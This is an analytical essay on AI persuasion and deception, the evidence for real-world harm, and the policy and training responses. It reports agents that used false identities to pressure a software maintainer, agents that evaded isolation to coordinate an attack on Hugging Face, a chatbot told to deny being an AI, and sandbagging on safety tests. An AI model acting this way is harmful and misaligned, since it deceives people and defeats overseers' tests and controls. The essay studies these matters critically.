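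If attention is the main obstacle, we would expect AI to have more influence where it already has people's attention. The cases that follow mostly fit this prediction, though none is a clean test of it.

### Influence operations that few people saw

Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on covert influence operations that used ChatGPT, including some from Russia, China and Iran. According to Tadepalli, the first report covered five operations and rated them on the Breakout Scale, a six-point measure of how far an operation spreads. None scored above 2, meaning none gained a significant real audience. Because nobody else was replying to their posts, many of the operations used ChatGPT to write replies.

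These reports are good evidence that people have tried to use AI to influence others, but weaker evidence of whether it persuaded anyone. A low score shows that few people saw the material, but doesn't measure how it affected them. The first report is also more than two years old. A developer can report only operations that used its own models and that it caught, so a skilled operation running on an open model would go unreported.

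The same problem affects what we notice ourselves. Tadepalli mentions that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, found hundreds of fake accounts arguing that Nvidia should be allowed to sell its chips to China. He doubts that such accounts have ever changed anyone's mind. He may be right, but a reader persuaded by one would probably not know it was fake, and the bots that people recognise are likely to be the least convincing.

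### The covert study on Reddit

On the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and can mark the replies that changed their view. Researchers at the University of Zurich had GPT-4o post comments from several anonymous accounts, without telling anyone that an AI wrote them. Linch reports that these accounts were better at changing people's minds than about 98% of real users.

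OpenAI had tested the same model in a more artificial way, by having contractors rate its written arguments against those of people on the forum. GPT-4o came out at about the 78th percentile. If persuasive skill follows a bell curve, that is 0.8 standard deviations above average, while the live result, at the 98th percentile, is 2.1 above, a difference of about 1.3. Part of this gap may exist because the contractors judged how good the arguments were, while the live test counted people who said they had changed their minds.

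The accounts also used false identities, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. Such identities can be very persuasive because personal experience is hard to argue with and rude to question. The high ranking therefore reflects the invented biographies as well as the quality of GPT-4o's arguments, and the comparison can't separate the two effects.

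The study also had no proper control group of human commenters. The researchers compared the AI accounts with the forum's ordinary users instead of randomly assigning some posts to the AI and others to people. The AI may have answered posts whose authors were easier to persuade, or put more effort into each reply than a person with limited time would. A percentile can also make a success rate sound higher than it is. If typical users change one mind in every hundred comments, an account that changes ten per hundred could rank near the top even though 90% of its comments change no one's mind.

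Forum members had agreed to have their opinions challenged, but not to take part in an experiment or confide in a fictional abuse victim. The researchers abandoned the study after a backlash. Linch calls it unethical but thinks the deception and lack of consent make the result more informative about the real world, since anyone who uses AI to manipulate people will also lie and won't ask for consent. That is a fair point about the method, but it doesn't fix the problem with the comparison. r/ChangeMyView is also an unusually easy place to persuade people, because they go there to be argued with.

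### Companion apps and long goodbyes

Companion apps offer a chatbot as a friend or partner. De Freitas and colleagues examined 1,200 farewells from users across six popular companion apps and found that roughly two in five of the chatbots' replies used emotional pressure. Some appealed to guilt, while others hinted at something the user would miss by leaving.

These replies came from products on the market, so they are evidence of real-world attempts at influence, whether or not anyone designed them to be manipulative. The evidence of effects comes from separate experiments, in which manipulative farewells increased people's activity after saying goodbye by up to 14-fold. People normally do very little in a chat after that point, so a 14-fold increase may amount to only a few more messages. People stayed mainly out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment, and the pressure also made them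 more inclined to give up the app, so a company that used it to keep customers could lose them.

### How criminals use language models

In a romance-baiting scam, a stranger builds a friendship or romance with someone online and eventually persuades them to put money into a fake investment. Victims often lose tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 people who had worked in these operations in Southeast Asia. Most were trafficking victims whom the gangs had forced to run the scams.

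The 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards all said they used ChatGPT every day. They used it to make rough drafts more fluent, translate messages into languages they didn't speak, and suggest replies based on a victim's recent messages. A few gangs were experimenting with having one worker use AI to conduct several conversations at once.

None of the insiders described a scam that AI ran from beginning to end. They said the main obstacle was cost, because forced labour was still cheaper than paying for a model. The gangs also kept the last stage, when the victim hands over money, for their most experienced people. In one division of about 300 people, 87% worked on the earlier stages of finding victims and winning their trust. Gressel and colleagues think AI could take over much of this work.

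The interviews establish that criminals use AI routinely, at least in the compounds these people came from, but they can't show how much more money the gangs make by using it. Better translation might let a gang reach victims in more countries without making any one victim easier to deceive.

Scammers also need to win over fewer people than politicians do. If one person in 100,000 loses $50,000, the gang makes an average of 50 cents for each person it contacts, whereas a party that changed one vote in 100,000 would have wasted its money. Gangs improve their chances by dropping anyone who seems poor, sceptical or slow to reply and concentrating on people who are lonely and responsive. Low response rates are therefore much less reassuring about fraud than about political chatbots.

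Moderation software has trouble detecting romance-baiting scams because the conversations are mostly friendly. Gressel and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write 250 such dialogues, each spanning a week, and tested three common moderation tools on them. No tool correctly flagged any of them. OpenAI's tool flagged 18.8%, but always for the wrong reason, such as treating a fond remark about someone's awkwardness as harassment. By contrast, Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 97.6% of tax scams, which use threats and urgent demands. Companies that rely on such tools could easily underestimate how often scammers use their models.

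### A week of building trust

Gressel and colleagues also compared an AI agent with people at the trust-building stage. Their 22 volunteers, mostly from a university community, agreed to chat with two partners on WhatsApp for a week as part of a study of how people form relationships online. They didn't know that one partner was an AI. Both partners followed a plan based on scammers' playbooks but kept the friendship platonic.

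The agent ran mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extra software to make it seem human. The software broke long replies into several short messages, added typing errors and delays, and kept a summary of each day's conversation. It could also restart the chat if the volunteer went quiet. The agent had instructions to deny being an AI. A few volunteers became suspicious, but nearly all of them accepted its excuses, such as an apology for being forgetful when it forgot a volunteer's name.

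On the seventh day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 10 volunteers (46%), and the human partners persuaded 4 (18%). Volunteers also rated the AI as more trustworthy overall, a difference unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.007).

The difference in compliance is less certain. Every volunteer dealt with both partners, so the comparison depends on how many people said yes to only one of them. If the four who said yes to the human were among the ten who said yes to the AI, six people complied only with the AI and nobody only with the human. A split that uneven would happen by chance about 3% of the time. If no volunteer said yes to both, the split would be ten to four, which would happen by chance about 18% of the time.

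The partners also recommended different apps, the AI a productivity app and the human a puzzle app, and each gave its own reason. People at a university might find a productivity app more useful whoever recommended it. A fairer test would have randomly assigned which partner recommended which app.

The human partners had six hours of training, far less experience than a professional scammer, and were doing this as part of their normal jobs. Volunteers sent 70–80% of their messages to the AI. The volunteers may have trusted the AI more because it was better company or because it had more time for them. Real scammers might have reduced this difference in trust, although they also have dozens of other victims.

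This was a small trial in fairly realistic conditions, and it did not measure how well AI scams work. It ran on an ordinary messaging app over several days, which is more lifelike than a 14-minute chat on a survey platform. But the volunteers had agreed to talk to each partner for at least 15 minutes a day, so the trial skipped the difficult step of getting a stranger to reply. Installing a free app is also a much smaller commitment than investing one's savings. Unlike the Reddit users, the volunteers had consented to take part in a study. An ethics board had approved the deception, and the researchers told the volunteers the truth at the end.

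### When agents put pressure on people and on each other

In all these cases, people set up the AI to influence someone or sold it as a companion. In two incidents in the summer of 2026, agents being tested went beyond the people taking part. In one, a test by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent used false identities to pressure a real person who maintained a piece of software. The Reddit accounts had used the same tactic, but here it failed because the maintainer refused.

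This case shows that an agent can attempt this kind of manipulation on someone outside the laboratory, and that the attempt can fail even when the agent invents people to support its case. One refusal isn't enough to estimate how often other maintainers would give in. A maintainer who is used to strangers demanding changes may be harder to pressure than someone who comes to a forum to be persuaded.

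The other incident had a much more serious outcome. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other but had found a way to exchange messages. As with the shops that kept their prices high, their cooperation harmed an outsider.

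The attack was real, but the agents may not have talked each other into it. If they ran on similar models and had similar tasks, many might have joined without any messages. To measure the messages' influence, researchers would have to rerun the evaluation in a sealed environment and randomly block some agents from reading them. If 58% of the agents joined with messages and 55% without, the messages would explain little of the recruitment, although they could still have made the attack more effective. If only 10% joined without them, the agents would have influenced each other more than most of the chatbots in this section influenced people.

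## Can the useful skills be kept while the harmful uses are limited?

Suppose Leila has high blood pressure but stopped taking her tablets a month ago. Her clinic gives her an AI assistant to get her to take them again. When she writes that she feels fine, an assistant that reads people well will guess that she expects to notice if her blood pressure is too high. It can truthfully explain that most people notice nothing, which may be enough to change her mind. It could also falsely warn her that one missed tablet undoes a month of treatment, which might work better.

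Both messages depend on the same guess about what Leila believes, so the clinic has a dual-use problem. It could ask for an assistant with weaker social skills, or for one trained not to mislead. Researchers could focus on skills that are little use for deception. Companies and governments could also restrict how people use the skills without limiting the skills themselves.

### Weakening the skill

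An assistant that only answers questions and never tries to persuade is unlikely to frighten Leila into anything, but it would also help fewer patients. Suppose 100 patients have stopped their tablets, 40 because they feel well, 35 because the tablets make them dizzy and 25 because of the cost. Suppose half of each group will sort the problem out if the assistant addresses their reason, and nobody will otherwise. An assistant that works out each patient's reason helps 50 people, while one that sends everybody the same explanation about symptoms helps only 20. That explanation could also harm the dizzy patients, who may need a different drug rather than encouragement to go back to the old one.

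These invented numbers may exaggerate the loss. In political experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, personal information made models only slightly more persuasive. But helping a dizzy patient takes more than changing her opinion. The assistant can't send her to her doctor unless it finds out that she is dizzy.

Weakening one assistant also does little to stop people who want to mislead patients, because they can use another one or train an open model to persuade, as researchers have done. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on the most dangerous capabilities, takes the view that reducing risk generally doesn't require reducing capability.

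A clinic would lose less by giving up particular features. For example, it could choose not to use software that writes a dozen replies to Leila and sends the one predicted to affect her most. That method made commercial models only slightly more persuasive, so a clinic using such a model would lose little by leaving the method out. The assistant would still understand Leila, but its replies would not be selected for their predicted effect on her.

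### Training the assistant not to mislead

Training can change how often an assistant misleads people while leaving it able to understand them. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested this with pairs of language models in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*. One model had something to gain from the conversation, and the other played a trusting listener. There were four tasks. A seller tried to get a buyer to come and see a house, and a nutritionist tried to persuade a patient to live more healthily, which is close to Leila's case. The other two involved asking for a charity donation and dividing up a set of items.

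Abdulhai and colleagues measured deception by what it did to the listener's beliefs:

misalignment = (distance from the truth after − distance from the truth before) / number of messages

Suppose Leila gives a 30% probability to the true claim that high blood pressure can cause damage without symptoms, and 10% to the false claim that one missed tablet undoes a month of treatment. Her distance from the truth is 0.7 + 0.1, or 0.8. After two messages from the frightening assistant, she gives the claims 90% and 80%. Her distance is now 0.1 + 0.8, or 0.9, so the misalignment is (0.9 − 0.8)/2 = 0.05. If the two messages come from an honest assistant instead, she gives the claims 90% and 10%. Her distance is then 0.1 + 0.1, or 0.2, so the misalignment is (0.2 − 0.8)/2 = −0.3.

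Twenty people rated 60 of the conversations for deception. This measure correlated more strongly with their ratings (0.79) than four other measures did (0.58 to 0.74). However, it can miss a deception because it adds up all the beliefs. If the frightening assistant had also taught Leila another true fact, moving her from 50% to 90% on it, her total distance would have fallen from 1.3 to 1.0. The assistant would then have scored as honest despite the false warning.

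On average, a judge model labeled 12% of the nutritionist's messages deceptive, compared with 36% of the seller's. Yet their misalignment scores, which Abdulhai and colleagues rescaled to run from 0 to 1, were almost the same (0.41 and 0.42). A patient can end up with false beliefs because of what a nutritionist leaves out, and a count of deceptive messages may miss this. But a language model also supplied the patient's beliefs, so that model may have caused some of the errors.

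Ordinary post-training, which turns a raw language model into an assistant, lowered the nutritionist's misalignment but raised the seller's. The nutritionist's fell from 0.44 to 0.13 in Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.52 to 0.33 in the 70B version, while the seller's rose from 0.37 to 0.49 in the 8B version and from 0.20 to 0.67 in the 70B. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that the raw models may have been too poor at selling to mislead anyone. If the incentive is what matters, Leila's clinic can't assume that an assistant that does well in health tests will stay honest once someone rewards it for every patient who restarts.

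Abdulhai and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on the house task to reduce deception directly. They tried several methods, including imitating a filtered set of conversations and reinforcement learning that rewarded low misalignment scores.

| Version of the model | Success at the task | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| The ordinary assistant version | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| After imitating filtered conversations | 0.52 | 0.25 |
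| After reinforcement learning | 0.40 | 0.11 |

Abdulhai and colleagues report a 77.6% reduction in deception, which compares the last row with the ordinary assistant. Compared with the model they started from, the reduction is 74%. They say this came "without significant sacrifice to task performance", but average success fell by almost a quarter. The imitation method removed less of the deception but did not lower average success, so a developer has to choose between reducing deception further and preserving task performance.

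An assistant can succeed less often without being less helpful. If a buyer wants a garage and learns that the house has none, both sides benefit if she doesn't visit. If 10 of the clinic's 50 successes came from the false warning, an honest assistant that persuades the other 40 patients is still as helpful to them. But those 10 may now go without tablets they need, and some doctors would think a small lie worth telling. The clinic should at least keep separate counts of patients who restart and understand why, and patients who restart because they believed something false.

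Telling a model to be truthful did not work reliably. On the house task, misalignment was lower with the instruction for Google's Gemma 2 27B (0.33, compared with 0.48 without it) but higher for the 70B Llama assistant (0.75, compared with 0.67). An instruction to be accurate made GPT-4o less persuasive when it argued for conspiracy theories, but did not eliminate its persuasive power.

There are good reasons not to expect the full 74% in a clinic. The trained model was small, and Abdulhai and colleagues tested it only on new conversations about the same task, so nobody knows whether a model trained this way as a seller would also be honest as a nutritionist. The listeners were language models that hadn't been told to be suspicious. The model was tested with the same score it was trained on, so it may partly have learned to produce whatever the scoring model rates highly. The results also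 varied widely between conversations, with a standard deviation of 0.21 around the average of 0.11.

Testing gets harder still if a model can tell when it is being tested. Suppose a trained assistant recognises 90% of tests and misleads people in 1% of those, but in 20% of all other conversations. Its measured rate will be

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%

Leila's case isn't a test, so her risk is 20%. A small model like Abdulhai and colleagues' may not be able to tell tests from real use, but the agents in the vending-machine experiments identified their setting as a simulation. OpenAI's research topics include a related problem, "sandbagging", in which models respond to safety tests very differently from how they would behave in real conditions. Evaluators can check for it by reusing real conversations as tests, and by comparing results when the model treats a conversation as a test with results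 when it doesn't.

Training for true beliefs also doesn't stop the assistant from frightening Leila with accurate statements. Suppose her chance of a stroke over ten years is 8% with the tablets and 12% without them. The assistant could say that stopping raises her risk by half, or that 4 more people in 100 like her would have a stroke if they stopped. Both are accurate, but the first sounds much worse. If the clinic wants to avoid needless fear, it has to measure that fear too, for instance by asking patients afterwards how large they think the risk is.

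### Favouring skills that help cooperation

Another proposal is to choose more carefully which skills to develop. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's 2022 seminar *New Directions in Cooperative AI*, Jesse Clifton and Sammy Martin argued for concentrating on skills that reliably improve people's welfare and avoiding those that are "dangerously dual-use". They called this differential progress on cooperative intelligence. For example, a training method would qualify if it raised an agent's success at giving honest advice from 60% to 70% but its success at deceiving people only from 40% to 41%, but it wouldn't qualify if it raised both by ten percentage points.

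The ability to make binding commitments looks like a good candidate. In Anna and Ben's dilemma, each user got 3 if both assistants were honest and 1 if both lied. If only one lied, its user got 5 and the other user got 0. If Anna's assistant can bind itself to be honest exactly when Ben's is, Ben will get 3 if his assistant is honest and 1 if it lies, so it will be honest even if the two assistants never meet again. Dafoe and colleagues point out that this kind of conditional commitment resolves the prisoner's dilemma.

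Unfortunately, commitments make threats credible too. Suppose the two assistants meet every week and have settled into honesty, which gives each user 3. Anna's assistant now binds itself to a new rule. It will lie in three weeks out of five, and if Ben's assistant ever lies in return, it will lie in every week after that. If Ben's assistant gives in, the weekly averages are

Ben: 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 0 = 1.2
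Anna: 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 5 = 4.2

If Ben's assistant fights back, Ben gets 1 nearly every week, so an assistant that thinks about the long run will give in. Anna then gains 1.2 a week and Ben loses 1.8. Without the binding rule, the threat would be much weaker, because Anna's assistant would also lose by carrying it out, and Ben's assistant could expect hers to back down.

Dafoe and colleagues suggest that commitments that need everyone's agreement, such as contracts, may favour cooperation more than commitments that one side can make alone. Ben, for example, would not sign a contract worth 1.2 to him when he already gets 3. The distinction is sensible, but requiring agreement protects only people who have a decent alternative and whose signature is needed. Two lamp shops could sign a contract to keep their price at £8, and their customers would pay the higher price without having any say in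 the contract.

The distinction also applies in Leila's clinic. She might agree to pay a £50 deposit that she gets back if she takes her tablets for a month. The deposit requires her consent and helps her do something she has chosen to do. If the clinic could fine her £50 without her consent, the same penalty would be coercion.

Dafoe and colleagues also suggest trusted mediators, reputation systems and hardware that can verify an observation, all of which make honest statements easier to believe. If Leila has a blood pressure monitor at home, an assistant that tells her the truth can point to the reading, and she will catch one that exaggerates it. Such checks favour honesty more than a general improvement in persuasion would. But the assistant could still mislead her by mentioning only the worst of her thirty readings.

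So far, differential progress is more a research programme than a safeguard. Clifton and Martin described their work on measuring it as early-stage. The Cooperative AI Foundation still invites proposals on how far the beneficial skills can be developed separately from the harmful ones. It also warns applicants that two areas of cooperation research may be dual-use: opponent-shaping, in which one agent influences how another learns, and peer incentivisation, in which agents reward or punish each other.

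Dispositions, like skills, can help or harm. The foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities* gives the example of punitiveness, which can support cooperation or worsen a conflict depending on the situation. An assistant that always punishes broken promises might keep two companies honest with each other, but it would be a poor companion for a patient who forgets her tablets.

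### Company thresholds

Rules about use don't require anyone to separate the good skills from the bad ones. Some AI companies have written such rules for themselves, in which certain levels of capability trigger extra precautions. Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025). Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1 of April 2026, applies the threshold to a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes situations as people interact with it. It must also be reasonable to expect additional harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI.

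Google DeepMind can still release a model that reaches the threshold, but it first has to develop safeguards, such as further safety training, monitoring, checks on users and action against accounts that misuse the model. It also has to write a safety case, a documented argument that the risk is acceptable, and get approval from an internal governance body. That body may consider whether other companies already offer a similar model with weaker protection. This is reasonable for any single release, but if every company reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them.

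Google DeepMind recommends protecting the model's weights, the numbers someone would need to copy it, against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. It recommends less protection than for models that could automate AI research because manipulation does harm more slowly and society can defend itself.

Google DeepMind labels the threshold exploratory, and the threshold's wording gives no figure for how large a change in belief counts as substantial. Google DeepMind (2026) presents its nine manipulation experiments as support for the threshold, but an odds ratio for choosing a fictional food supplement is far from an estimate of harm at severe scale.

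The threshold would probably make no difference to Leila. Her clinic wants the assistant to change beliefs and behaviour in a high-stakes setting, and it has too few patients for any harm to reach a severe scale. Google DeepMind also lists manipulation under misuse, meaning people using a model to cause harm. An assistant that comes to use scare tactics because they get patients to restart doesn't fit that description well.

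OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion from the risks tracked in its framework in April 2025. The first version had tracked it alongside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. Fortune (2025) reported that some critics singled out this change. OpenAI now tracks a capability only if its risk meets five criteria. The harm must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Severe means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

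OpenAI's stated reason is that the risks of persuasion "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", and that many of them need society-wide solutions. It still studies persuasion, bans the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigates influence operations. It doesn't say which criteria persuasion fails. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, could find only one technical explanation, the requirement that harm be immediate or impossible to remedy. He objects that mass persuasion might be impossible to stop or undo once it starts.

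The evidence on this is mixed. Corrections worked in the conspiracy experiments, which supports OpenAI's position, but they were given immediately. Decisions are also harder to reverse than beliefs. The clinic can correct Leila's false idea about missed tablets next week, but it can't undo what happens if she panics tonight and takes ten at once. The same is true on a larger scale in an election, where correcting voters afterwards doesn't change who won.

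### What European law requires

In Europe, OpenAI nevertheless has to address manipulation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how it meets its legal obligations, including those under the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which covers the most capable models. The framework lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks, alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. OpenAI defines harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behavior" and gives influence operations and election interference as examples.

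Google DeepMind sets a threshold for manipulation but gives no number for it. OpenAI includes manipulation among four risks and sets three tiers of capability for each of the others, but none for manipulation. It calls its approach exploratory and argues that monitoring after release often deals with manipulation better than testing a model beforehand.

In this framework, severe harm includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. Manipulation doesn't fit that description neatly because it can harm many people separately. Suppose 6 million patients use the same assistant, and it frightens one in 10,000 of them, or 600 people, into a dangerous overdose. If one in ten of those people dies, there are 60 deaths, but they are spread over months and across unconnected homes, so it isn't clear that they would count as a single incident.

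The EU's AI Act applies more directly to Leila. Article 5(1)(a), as quoted by the law firm blog Inside Privacy, bans AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" with the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. *Prohibited practices*, a guide by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, stresses that the ban applies only when several conditions all hold, including that the distortion causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

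The table gives a rough reading of how the ban would apply to the clinic. A court might see some of these cases differently.

| What happens | Manipulative or deceptive technique? | Significant harm likely? | Banned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant explains the risk honestly, and Leila restarts | No | No | No |
| It explains the risk honestly, but she restarts at a dangerous dose | No | Perhaps | No |
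| It gives the false warning, and she restarts safely | Yes | No | Probably not |
| It gives the false warning to anxious patients who are likely to overdose | Yes | Yes | Probably |

The ban therefore applies only when there is both process harm and outcome harm. This article probably allows a lie that makes Leila healthier, even though the lie bypasses her judgment, but other laws or medical ethics may forbid it. Requiring harm keeps the ban from covering every pushy advert, but it also means regulators will find the clearest cases only when somebody is likely to be badly hurt.

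It is less clear whether the ban applies when nobody meant to manipulate anyone. The word "purposefully" suggests that intent is required, but the article also covers systems that only have the effect of distorting behaviour. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* argues that the ban applies even without an intention to manipulate. That reading matters for an assistant that learned scare tactics because its training rewarded restarts. If the ban required intent, the clinic and the developer could both truthfully say that they never asked for those tactics.

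### Monitoring and disclosure

Most of these rules depend on somebody noticing the manipulation. Suppose one in 1,000 of the assistant's conversations misleads a patient, and a monitoring program catches 80% of these but wrongly flags 2% of the rest. In 100,000 conversations, it flags 80 of the 100 misleading ones and 1,998 others. Only about one flag in 26 is correct, so people have to read 2,078 conversations to find the 80, and the other 20 go unnoticed.

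Real tools can do much worse than this, as Gressel and colleagues found with friendly romance-scam messages. Unlike a general chat service, a clinic has Leila's medical record and can use it to check what the assistant tells her about her own health. But if Leila knows that her doctor might read the conversation, she may not admit that she stopped taking her tablets, and then the assistant can't help her. Developers also can't monitor open models that people run on their own computers.

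Disclosure relies on patients to do some of the checking themselves. OpenAI supports technical standards and state laws on content provenance, which let people check where a picture or text came from, and the AI Act separately requires some uses of AI to be disclosed and labelled. Knowing that an AI wrote a message helps if someone is posing as a doctor, but it helps much less in judging whether the message is true. Participants in the conspiracy experiments knew they were talking to an AI, and it could still mislead them.

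Leila would learn more from being told what the assistant is trying to achieve and whether anyone profits if it succeeds. If the clinic earns a bonus for each patient who restarts, she has reason to check the warning about missed tablets with a pharmacist, though the warning may still be true. Disclosure also doesn't make a practice legal if Article 5 prohibits it.
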